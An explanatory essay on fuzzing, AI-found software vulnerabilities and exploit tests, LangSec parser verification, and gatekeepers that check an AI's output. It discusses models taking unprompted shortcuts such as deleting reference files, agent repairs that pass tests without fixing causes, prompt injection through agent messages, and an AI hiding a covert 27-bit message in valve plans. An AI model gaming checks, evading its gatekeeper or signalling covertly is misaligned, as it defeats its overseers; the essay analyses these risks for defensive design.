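Security researchers have long searched for unintended behavior. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. AFL, a fuzzer by Michał Zalewski, also records which paths each input takes through the program. AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that an input that causes a new transition inside the program joins a queue of inputs to be altered further.

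Zalewski (2014), in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, gave AFL a program that reads JPEG images and a file containing only the word "hello", but no information about the JPEG format. The program rejected the file. AFL soon found that a certain first byte made the program take a slightly different path through its code before rejecting the file. It kept that byte and then found the second byte of a valid header in the same way. After about six hours on eight processor cores and several hundred million trials, AFL produced a valid image, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

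This works only if the program reacts to partial success. A byte has 256 possible values. If a program checks n bytes one after another, a fuzzer needs at most 256 × n trials to get them all right. If the program compares them all in one step, n − 1 correct bytes look no different from none, and the fuzzer may need 256ⁿ trials:

| Fixed bytes | Checked one by one | Checked all at once |
|---|---|---|
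| 2 | 512 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4.3 billion |
| 8 | 2,048 | 18 billion billion |

Zalewski therefore expected AFL to be much less successful with PNG images, which start with eight fixed bytes. PNG files also contain checksums, numbers computed from the data to reveal damage. If a fuzzer changes the data but not the checksum, a strict decoder rejects the file before the change can have any effect.

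When Zalewski ran the fuzzer AFL on the command-line interpreter Bash, the fuzzer generated valid scripts. Bash scripts can express any computation, but AFL favors inputs that reach new paths through the interpreter, whether or not they do anything useful.

### What language models added to fuzzing

In August 2025, DARPA, a US military research agency, tested how much language models could improve such searches. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours to find flaws planted in real open-source software. Much of this software reads complex formats such as PDF, XML, spreadsheets and compressed archives. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found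 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later raised the number of real flaws to 25. They also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws under ideal conditions, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each target. The following counts combine that test with the competition's results:

| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
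| Within reach of the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the discovery of the 22 additional flaws mainly to language models. Some of these flaws could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular structure. Others required input that matched a pattern, or that was encoded or compressed in a certain way. A model can read the parser's code and work out what kind of file would get through. All the teams that used models to generate test files had them write Python scripts to do so. Such a script can compress data or calculate a checksum exactly, so its files can pass checks that stop a simple fuzzer.

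The systems had some help, since 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that pointed to a recent change in the code. They could not trigger two flaws in the C programs because doing so required cryptographic or similar calculations, in which the models kept making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the models use tools to check their work.

Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents, both based on the early 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repair the planted flaws. A repair passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, no longer crashed on the known input and passed its functional tests. Human reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 passing repairs and 26 of the other's 57. Some repairs stopped an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of fixing its cause. Another gave the edges of an image the wrong colors, but the tests didn't check those colors. The agents may simply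 have made mistakes, but a system that relied on the automatic checks would have accepted these repairs either way.

### Flaws in parsers, fonts and sandboxes

The numbers have grown enormously since then. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of vulnerabilities that its models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
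| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so the false-positive rate was about 6%. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and serious findings had priority, so the rate among the rest could be different. Over 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review.

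Several of the published flaws resemble attacks on restricted formats that people found years earlier:

| Software | Flaw that the models found | Earlier relative |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice, an office suite | A check on a font's stack of hints uses twice the array's real size | The font in the Duqu attack, which wrote past the end of a table |
| ClamAV, a virus scanner | An overflowing count in a 7z archive leads to a write outside reserved memory | The overflowing count of shapes in FORCEDENTRY |
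| Twig, a template language | An unusual form of assignment bypasses the sandbox | The spread syntax that escaped from n8n |

The models also found flaws in video codecs, which, like JBIG2, decode compressed pictures. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by PC Gamer, Mythos Preview found a weakness in the widely used video library FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. Several hundred runs turned up further bugs in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 codecs. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

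Other organizations had similar results. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

The search of Wasmtime with language models is especially relevant because Wasmtime checks programs before it runs them. According to Bytecode Alliance, Wasmtime published 12 advisories in April 2026, three times as many as in all of 2025, and 11 of the 12 came from that search. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971*, the flaw in Cranelift's rules for ARM processors let a module read and write any part of the host's memory. The search therefore found a way for a checked program to gain access that the format was designed to prevent.

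### From a crash to a working attack

An attacker who finds a flaw that crashes a program still has to turn that flaw into a way to control the program, which Dullien calls programming the weird machine.

Anthropic tested whether its models could turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each model had five attempts per flaw, or 250 in total. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview produced an attack that ran arbitrary code in 181 attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in two. Each attempt started from a known crash, and Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so the test measured only part of what a real attack requires.

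Mythos Preview can also do more of the work by itself. Anthropic reports that engineers without security training asked it in the evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model can turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine these into complete attacks. A primitive is a reusable operation, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address, and corresponds to an instruction of a weird machine. Models can therefore program weird machines when asked.

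### From finding bugs to recovering computation

Bug-finding ability doesn't automatically include the ability to build a computer from a stylesheet or a font. The evidence for the steps in between varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploit a faulty test program while pursuing another goal | Direct, from evolved programs and language models |
| Find flaws in parsers, codecs and sandboxes on request | Direct, with thousands of confirmed flaws |
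| Produce files that satisfy a complicated format | Direct, from DARPA's competition |
| Turn a known flaw into control of a program | Direct, in tests with some defenses removed |
| Find a way for accepted bytecode to escape its limits | Direct, from the developers' search of Wasmtime |
| Build a bounded circuit from a format's ordinary features | Partial, from the QR code font that a person made with several models |
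| Design a universal computer in a restricted format | Inferred |
| Use such a computer in a checked answer without being asked | Inferred |

One argument for the last two steps is that language models depend less on step-by-step feedback than fuzzers do. A half-built universal computer usually does nothing, so a blind search gets no sign that it is on the right track. People planned the mov construction and x86CSS in advance, and models can also plan, as the systems in DARPA's competition did when they worked out from source code which files would reach a flaw. Researchers could also guide a search by rewarding each working part, such as a logic gate, a stored bit or a clock.

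For many formats, a model that has read about an existing construction only needs to adapt it. Dolan's proof that mov is Turing-complete is public, and Domas's compiler already turns C programs into mov instructions. Designers can therefore expect a model to take as long as human discoverers did only if nobody has yet described the format's unintended computational power.

Predicting when a model would do this unprompted is harder. Most of the unprompted shortcuts saved work. The kernels computed nothing, and the program that deleted the reference files never had to produce the right output. Building a universal computer inside a restricted format takes more work and gains nothing if a simple answer scores just as well. With Thompson's circuit and the robot's gripper, however, the restriction stood in the way of the task itself. If this pattern carries over to language models, unprompted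 workarounds are most likely where a restricted language is too weak for the task the model has to do in it.

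## Designs that parse and check everything first

If AI models can find thousands of flaws in parsers, one response is to write parsers with fewer flaws. LangSec researchers, who treat input handling as language recognition, have argued for this since 2011.

### LangSec's rules

Sassaman and colleagues consider a program broken if it can't reliably tell valid input from invalid input, no matter how well the rest of it works. Their advice amounts to four rules:

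| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Define the valid inputs with a formal grammar | Without one, nobody can say whether a parser is correct |
| Keep the grammar as weak as the job allows, and no stronger than deterministic context-free | Beyond that level, no general method can tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs |
| Recognize the whole input before acting on any of it | A program that acts early may already have done damage when it reaches the invalid part |
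| Make sure that all programs read the same input the same way | Attackers can exploit any difference |

A language is deterministic context-free if a machine with one stack can recognize it from left to right without guessing. The machine can recognize nested brackets by adding an item to the stack for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. It can't recognize palindromes such as "abba" without guessing where the middle is. Palindromes still have an unambiguous grammar, meaning one that gives each string only one structure, so Sassaman and colleagues are wrong to equate deterministic grammars with unambiguous ones.

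A "shotgun parser" breaks the third rule by scattering its checks throughout the code that processes the data. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a LangSec presentation, describes it as a typical bad pattern.

A 2006 attack on digital signatures shows why programs should check the whole input. In the PKCS#1 signature format, a fixed-size block contains padding, the name of a hash algorithm and the hash. Daniel Bleichenbacher forged signatures that some programs accepted because they didn't check the padding correctly. Sassaman and colleagues describe a recognizer that accepts a block only if the hash ends exactly at the last byte. They also prove that this format, which they use as a model, is not context-free and so breaks their second rule.

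A recognizer can also be too weak. Several tools against SQL injection used finite-state machines to describe the database queries that a website may send. Such a machine can't match brackets that may be nested to any depth. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in PostgreSQL's grammar that require this ability, although the developers of one tool wrote that lacking it made no difference in practice. Sassaman and colleagues' own example, a tool called Dejector, starts from the database's grammar and keeps only the rules needed for a set of known good queries. It rejects any query with a different structure. The drawback is that Dejector depends on one particular version of the database's parser.

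### One certificate, several names

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate in a format called X.509, which links the site's name to its encryption key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the named site and then signs the certificate. The authority and the browser each read the name with their own software. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, found names that the two would read differently:

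| What the applicant puts in the request | What the authority sees | What the browsers of the time saw |
|---|---|---|
| Four names: badguy.com, bank.com, bank2.com and * | Only the first, if it uses the common software OpenSSL | Internet Explorer trusted the first three. Firefox trusted only the last, which matches every site |
| bank.com, then a null byte, then .badguy.com | A name that belongs to badguy.com | Both browsers stopped at the null byte and read bank.com |
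| bank.com in a field whose number ends in 2⁶⁴ + 3 | An unknown field, which it ignores | Internet Explorer's count wrapped around to 3, the number for a site's name |

In each case, the applicant only has to prove control of badguy.com to get a certificate that lets them impersonate the bank. The attack doesn't rely on a memory error. LangSec researchers call such a disagreement a parser differential. They look for these differentials by giving two programs the same input and comparing the structures each builds.

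A precise grammar would specify whether a name may contain a null byte, and a correct parser wouldn't let the field number wrap around. The four names are a harder problem, because two programs could build the same list and still differ in which entry they use. To prevent this, the format must allow only one name, or its standard must define what several names mean.

Fifield warns of the same problem with separate filters for zip files. Sassaman and colleagues make the same point about intrusion detection systems, which monitor the data going to a vulnerable program. To recognize an attack, the system has to predict how the program will read that data, which can be as hard as fixing the program.

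### Why most formats break the second rule

Many formats contain a length field, a number that specifies how much data follows. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, gives a simple example in which "3aaa" is valid but "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can express this rule in general. The paper classifies JSON and web addresses as context-free, but not PNG images, zip files, Linux executables, TCP/IP packets or the encoding used for X.509 certificates.

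A finite-state machine could in principle handle a 32-bit length field, but it would be far too large to build. The calc-regular languages, a newer class of formal languages, are more practical because they include length fields and can still be parsed in time proportional to the input's length.

The reason for the second rule is also weaker than it sounds. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* advises against stronger grammars wherever security depends on parsers being equivalent, but someone can still prove that two particular parsers follow the same specification. Verified parsers rely on such proofs.

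### From grammars to proven parsers

LangSec researchers built two such tools. Hammer is a library for building large parsers from small ones, such as one that reads a number and then that many bytes. Nail takes a grammar and generates both a parser and code that writes files in the same format. Both tools keep the definition of the format in one place, where a reviewer can compare it with the standard, but neither proves that the resulting parser is correct.

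EverParse, from Microsoft Research, adds such proofs. A programmer describes a format in a language called 3D, which resembles the type definitions of C. EverParse translates the description into F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and generates C code from it. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, list four guarantees:

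| Guarantee | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | Access outside the memory set aside for the data |
| Arithmetic safety | Overflows in calculations with lengths and positions |
| Functional correctness | Accepting an input that the description forbids, or rejecting one that it allows |
| No double fetches | Checking one value and then using another |

A double fetch can go wrong when a virtual machine shares memory with its host. Suppose the host reads a length of 16 and approves it, and the virtual machine then changes the length to 1,600. When the host reads the length again to copy the data, it uses a value it never checked. EverParse's code avoids this by never reading the same byte twice.

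The arithmetic check applies to the description too. Suppose the second of two 32-bit numbers must be at least 10 larger than the first. If the rule only requires the second minus the first to be at least 10, the pair 5 and 3 would pass, because the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,294. F\* rejects this rule until the programmer adds a condition that the second number is not smaller than the first.

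By 2022, Microsoft had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 message types, mainly in the networking part of Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. Ramananandro reported in a 2025 talk, *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, that EverParse's code checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud. About 6,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C.

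The proofs are automatic, but writing the descriptions took about one person-year. Ramananandro's group therefore has AI agents draft them from documentation and existing code. Another tool generates test packets and checks whether the new parser and the old one give the same results. People still have to review the draft, because imperfect code and incomplete documentation aren't enough to determine what the format should be. If the old parser accepts a dangerous packet and the draft copies this behavior, EverParse will prove that the new parser accepts it too.

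### Only one way to write each value

EverParse originally handled mostly flat formats. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extended it to CBOR, a binary relative of JSON in which lists can contain other lists. A simple parser for nested data uses more stack memory at each level, so a deeply nested file can crash it, whereas the new parsers use a constant amount of stack memory at any depth.

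They also proved that a restricted form of CBOR is non-malleable, meaning that each value has exactly one encoding. Ordinary CBOR is malleable because it can store the number 5, for example, in one, two or more bytes. Suppose a server blocks a stolen access token by storing a hash of it. If the token's format is malleable, an attacker may be able to re-encode the token with the same content but a different hash.

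Ramananandro and colleagues also built a generator for parsers of specific CBOR message types. They used it in a verified implementation of signing under COSE, a standard that vaccine certificates use. They first had to adapt the published COSE message definitions so that they could prove them unambiguous.

According to Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats*, the CBOR library so far supports only the restricted form and no floating-point numbers. Users also have to trust F\* and an automatic solver, the translation to C or Rust, the final compiler, and the researchers' reading of standards written in English. If two companies read an ambiguous sentence differently, each could prove its parser correct, but the parsers would still disagree.

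### PDF and the limits of starting over

A new protocol can adopt a simple grammar, but billions of PDF files already exist. DARPA's SafeDocs program funded work on existing formats like PDF. One result was DaeDaLus, a language for describing data formats, which can generate C++ parsers from those descriptions. Another was Parsley, whose descriptions resemble grammars but can also depend on values read earlier in the file. The Arlington model is a machine-readable list of the objects a PDF may contain, the entries each object may have, and the types of those entries. A program can use it to compare real files with the standard.

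Lucas and colleagues put PDF in the class that needs a Turing machine. A PDF contains a table of its objects' positions, so the parser has to jump around the file. As in Fifield's zip bomb, two entries can point to overlapping data. Even a perfect parser for PDF's outer structure would have passed the image in the FORCEDENTRY attack to the faulty JBIG2 decoder.

Real PDFs often break the standard. For example, the cross-reference table may list the wrong positions for objects. Many PDF readers then search the file for its objects and rebuild the table. Two readers may repair the same file differently, so even a clear standard doesn't guarantee that they agree. A strict parser avoids this problem by rejecting the file, but a user who has no other copy then can't read the document.

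Such tolerance follows Postel's law, an early internet principle: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Sassaman and colleagues argue that it helped programs work together but made them less secure.

A compromise is to parse a file strictly and write out a clean copy for the old program. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe, 2015) describes a tool called Blitzableiter that did this for Flash animations, so the vulnerable Flash Player received only well-formed files. Rewriting removes malformed structures, but a well-formed harmful program can still get through.

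### A language that agents can extend

New formats face pressure to grow. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a message language for software agents whose vocabulary can grow at runtime while the language stays deterministic context-free. It has eight built-in message types, such as "tell" and "ask". An agent can define a dialect, which is a set of new message types with templates that translate them into the built-in ones. For example, a logistics dialect could turn "track this package" into a "tell" message to a tracking service. A dialect's definition is itself a CBCL message, so agents can send it to each other.

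An agent checks a dialect against three rules before installing it. No template may refer to itself, even indirectly. The dialect must declare limits on nesting, output size and checking time, and its output may not exceed 8,192 characters. The dialect also may not redefine a built-in message type.

Banning self-reference doesn't by itself keep messages small, since XML has the same ban and still allows the billion laughs attack. CBCL prevents this attack with a size limit. The agent also never feeds an expanded message back into the expander, which rules out the double evaluation that made n8n's forms vulnerable.

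Combining languages can make them harder to parse. Suppose one dialect allows some number of a's followed by equally many b's, and another allows twice as many b's as a's. A deterministic machine with one stack can recognize either dialect but not the two combined, because the a's don't indicate whether one or two b's should follow for each a. CBCL solves this by putting the dialect's name in front of each message, so the parser can apply the right rules from the start.

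O'Connor proved in the proof checker Lean that the parser accepts exactly the specified grammar and that installing a dialect keeps the language deterministic context-free. The faster Rust version is not proved correct, but O'Connor tested it against the proven parser.

These guarantees limit what CBCL can express. A template can't add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum or check that a reply belongs to an earlier message. Agents have to do these things in ordinary code, which the proofs don't cover. CBCL also doesn't rule out prompt injection, in which text from a stranger tricks a language model into following instructions. O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses this problem because the parser always separates instructions from data. But a "tell" message can contain any English sentence, and a language model that reads it later may still follow it, even though the parser correctly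 treated it as data.

### What happens after the parser

A proven parser closes the QUIRK route where data enters a program. It can't fix faults in the compiler, the processor, or code that runs later.

It does little about the DATA route, since even a perfect CSS parser would accept the stylesheet that emulates an 8086 processor.

Having all programs use the same grammar partly closes the COMPOSITION route. But input that is harmless to the program that parses it can still be dangerous to the next one. Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, distinguishes processing flaws, where a program mishandles its own input, from forwarding flaws, where it passes malicious input on to another service such as a database. LangSec's usual remedies address processing flaws.

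Preventing forwarding flaws requires care when a program writes its output. Suppose a bookshop's website puts a publisher's name into a database query between single quotation marks. The name O'Reilly contains the same mark, so the database would treat the name as ending after the O. Rejecting the mark would prevent anyone from searching for O'Reilly. The website should instead encode the mark, for example by doubling it, so that the database reads it as part of the name.

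Hermerschmidt and colleagues express this as a condition on the code that writes a document:

parse(write(x)) = x

This must hold for every x, even if an attacker chose some of the text in it. The writing code is generated from the same grammar as the parser. If one language is embedded in another, such as JavaScript in a web page, the program must encode the inner language first, and the reader must decode the outer one first. Poll warns against encoding data as soon as it arrives, because it may not yet be clear whether the data will go into a query, a file name or a web page, and each needs a different encoding.

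One of the certificate attacks relied on a mistake of this kind. OpenSSL could print a certificate's fields on one line without encoding them. An applicant could call their company "Badguy Inc/CN=" followed by a site's name, and the printed line would seem to contain an extra field with that name.

### Whether Turing completeness matters

Dullien's objection to Turing completeness as a measure of exploitability also applies to LangSec. The attack on the password store needed one flipped bit and two inputs, so a weak input language wouldn't have prevented it. FORCEDENTRY used a format without loops, and the billion laughs file uses a format without recursion.

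LangSec's reply concerns the defender's task of validating input, which *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* describes as judging what effect the input will have on the program that receives it. If the input can be any program, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for this. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* goes further and says that even recognizing valid input is undecidable for Turing-complete input languages.

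That slogan confuses an input's syntax with its behavior. Sassaman and colleagues make the same mistake when they list HTML5 plus CSS3 as an undecidable input language because it can run Rule 110. Lucas and colleagues are more careful about JavaScript in PDFs, pointing out that a program can check a script's syntax but can't decide in general whether the script will run without errors.

The reply therefore holds where safety depends on what an input will do. A checker may not need to predict the behavior of a stylesheet that can only change colors, but it does need to predict the behavior of a program that runs inside the kernel. A weak language makes this prediction possible, but someone still has to decide which behaviors are acceptable.

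### A gatekeeper for an AI's output

A language model's output is untrusted input for the program that receives it, because anyone who can influence the prompt may be able to influence the output. In *Research Report*, von Hippel and Miyazono therefore argue that AI security is a LangSec problem. They focus on structured outputs, where a model fills in a fixed format such as JSON, and on tool use, where its output makes a program do something. At one company that routes requests to models, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tools.

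They report that developers often ask the model for a certain format, try to parse the answer and convert whatever they get. A missing field may then become an undefined value that causes trouble later. One remedy is to use an automaton to restrict which symbols the model can produce next, so the output always fits the grammar. The receiving program should still check the output unless it can trust the system that applied the restriction.

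For tools, they propose policies such as "the database tool never deletes data", which a grammar can enforce by leaving out the commands that delete. Another example, a limit of 100 weather queries per second, requires the checker to keep count. They also mention a model that uses its email tool for phishing. A grammar is of little help there, since a fraudulent email can have the same structure as an honest one.

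*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), proposes checking the effects of an AI's output as well as its form. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the actions meet the specification according to the model. A gatekeeper built this way would let an output through only with such a proof. As in proof-carrying code, the AI could supply the proof and a small trusted program could check it.

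Critics of such guarantees object that the proof only covers a model of the world. Even EverParse's proofs depend on how people read a written standard, and a standard is much easier to describe completely than a city or a human body. Finding proofs may be easier than modeling the world accurately. Von Hippel and Miyazono considered it an open question whether AI systems could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. A year later, O'Connor used Claude Code and Codex to help with CBCL's 176 machine-checked theorems.

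### Eight numbers for two valves

Suppose an AI controls a water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. Every four hours it sends a plan of exactly eight bytes, one setting from 0 to 10 for each valve in each hour. Each unit lets through one cubic meter per hour. The tank starts with 50 cubic meters and must stay between 20 and 80.

There are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible plans. The format has no length field, no optional parts and no second way to write the same plan. After the parser accepts a plan, the gatekeeper calculates the level for each hour:

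new level = old level + inlet setting − outlet setting

With the outlet closed throughout, three plans would fare as follows:

| Inlet settings | Calculated levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 12 | None | The parser rejects the plan, because 12 is not a setting |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | The gatekeeper rejects the plan, because the level passes 80 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 60, 70, 80, 80 | The gatekeeper accepts the plan |

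If the AI sends the accepted plan twice and the gatekeeper checks it against a starting level of 50 both times, it will approve both and the tank would reach 110. This is COMPOSITION over time, since the plan is safe to run once but not twice. The gatekeeper has to start each check from the measured level.

Each design choice removes some risks and leaves others:

| Design choice | Route it closes | What remains |
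|---|---|---|
| Eight numbers with no conditions or loops | DATA, since a plan can't contain a program | Harmful combinations of permitted settings |
| A proven parser that reads the whole plan before any valve moves | QUIRK in the parser | Faults in the compiler, the hardware and the valve controller |
| The controller receives the parsed numbers, not the original bytes | COMPOSITION through parser differentials | The controller might confuse the inlet with the outlet |
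| A calculation that starts from the measured level | COMPOSITION through a series of plans | Errors in the sensor or the formula |

The list of settings can also carry a message. Choosing among 214 million plans conveys about 27 bits, so the AI could send information to anyone who can observe the valves. The gatekeeper could reduce the amount of information by allowing fewer plans, but this would also reduce control over the tank.

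The restriction on the AI also prevents it from reacting to a surprise for up to four hours, because a plan can't include an instruction such as "close the inlet if the level passes 75". The operators might want to add conditions to the language, which would make its plans harder to check.

The largest remaining risk is physical. If the inlet lets through 10% more water than the formula assumes, the accepted plan fills the tank to 83 instead of 80. Closing the inlet abruptly from 10 to 0 can also send a pressure wave through the pipe and damage it. The formula doesn't include pressure, so the gatekeeper would accept the plan with a valid proof. An engineer who knew about the danger could limit how quickly the settings change. A float valve that shuts the inlet mechanically at 80 would prevent the overfilling without any formula, but it would cause a pressure wave itself if it shut too quickly.
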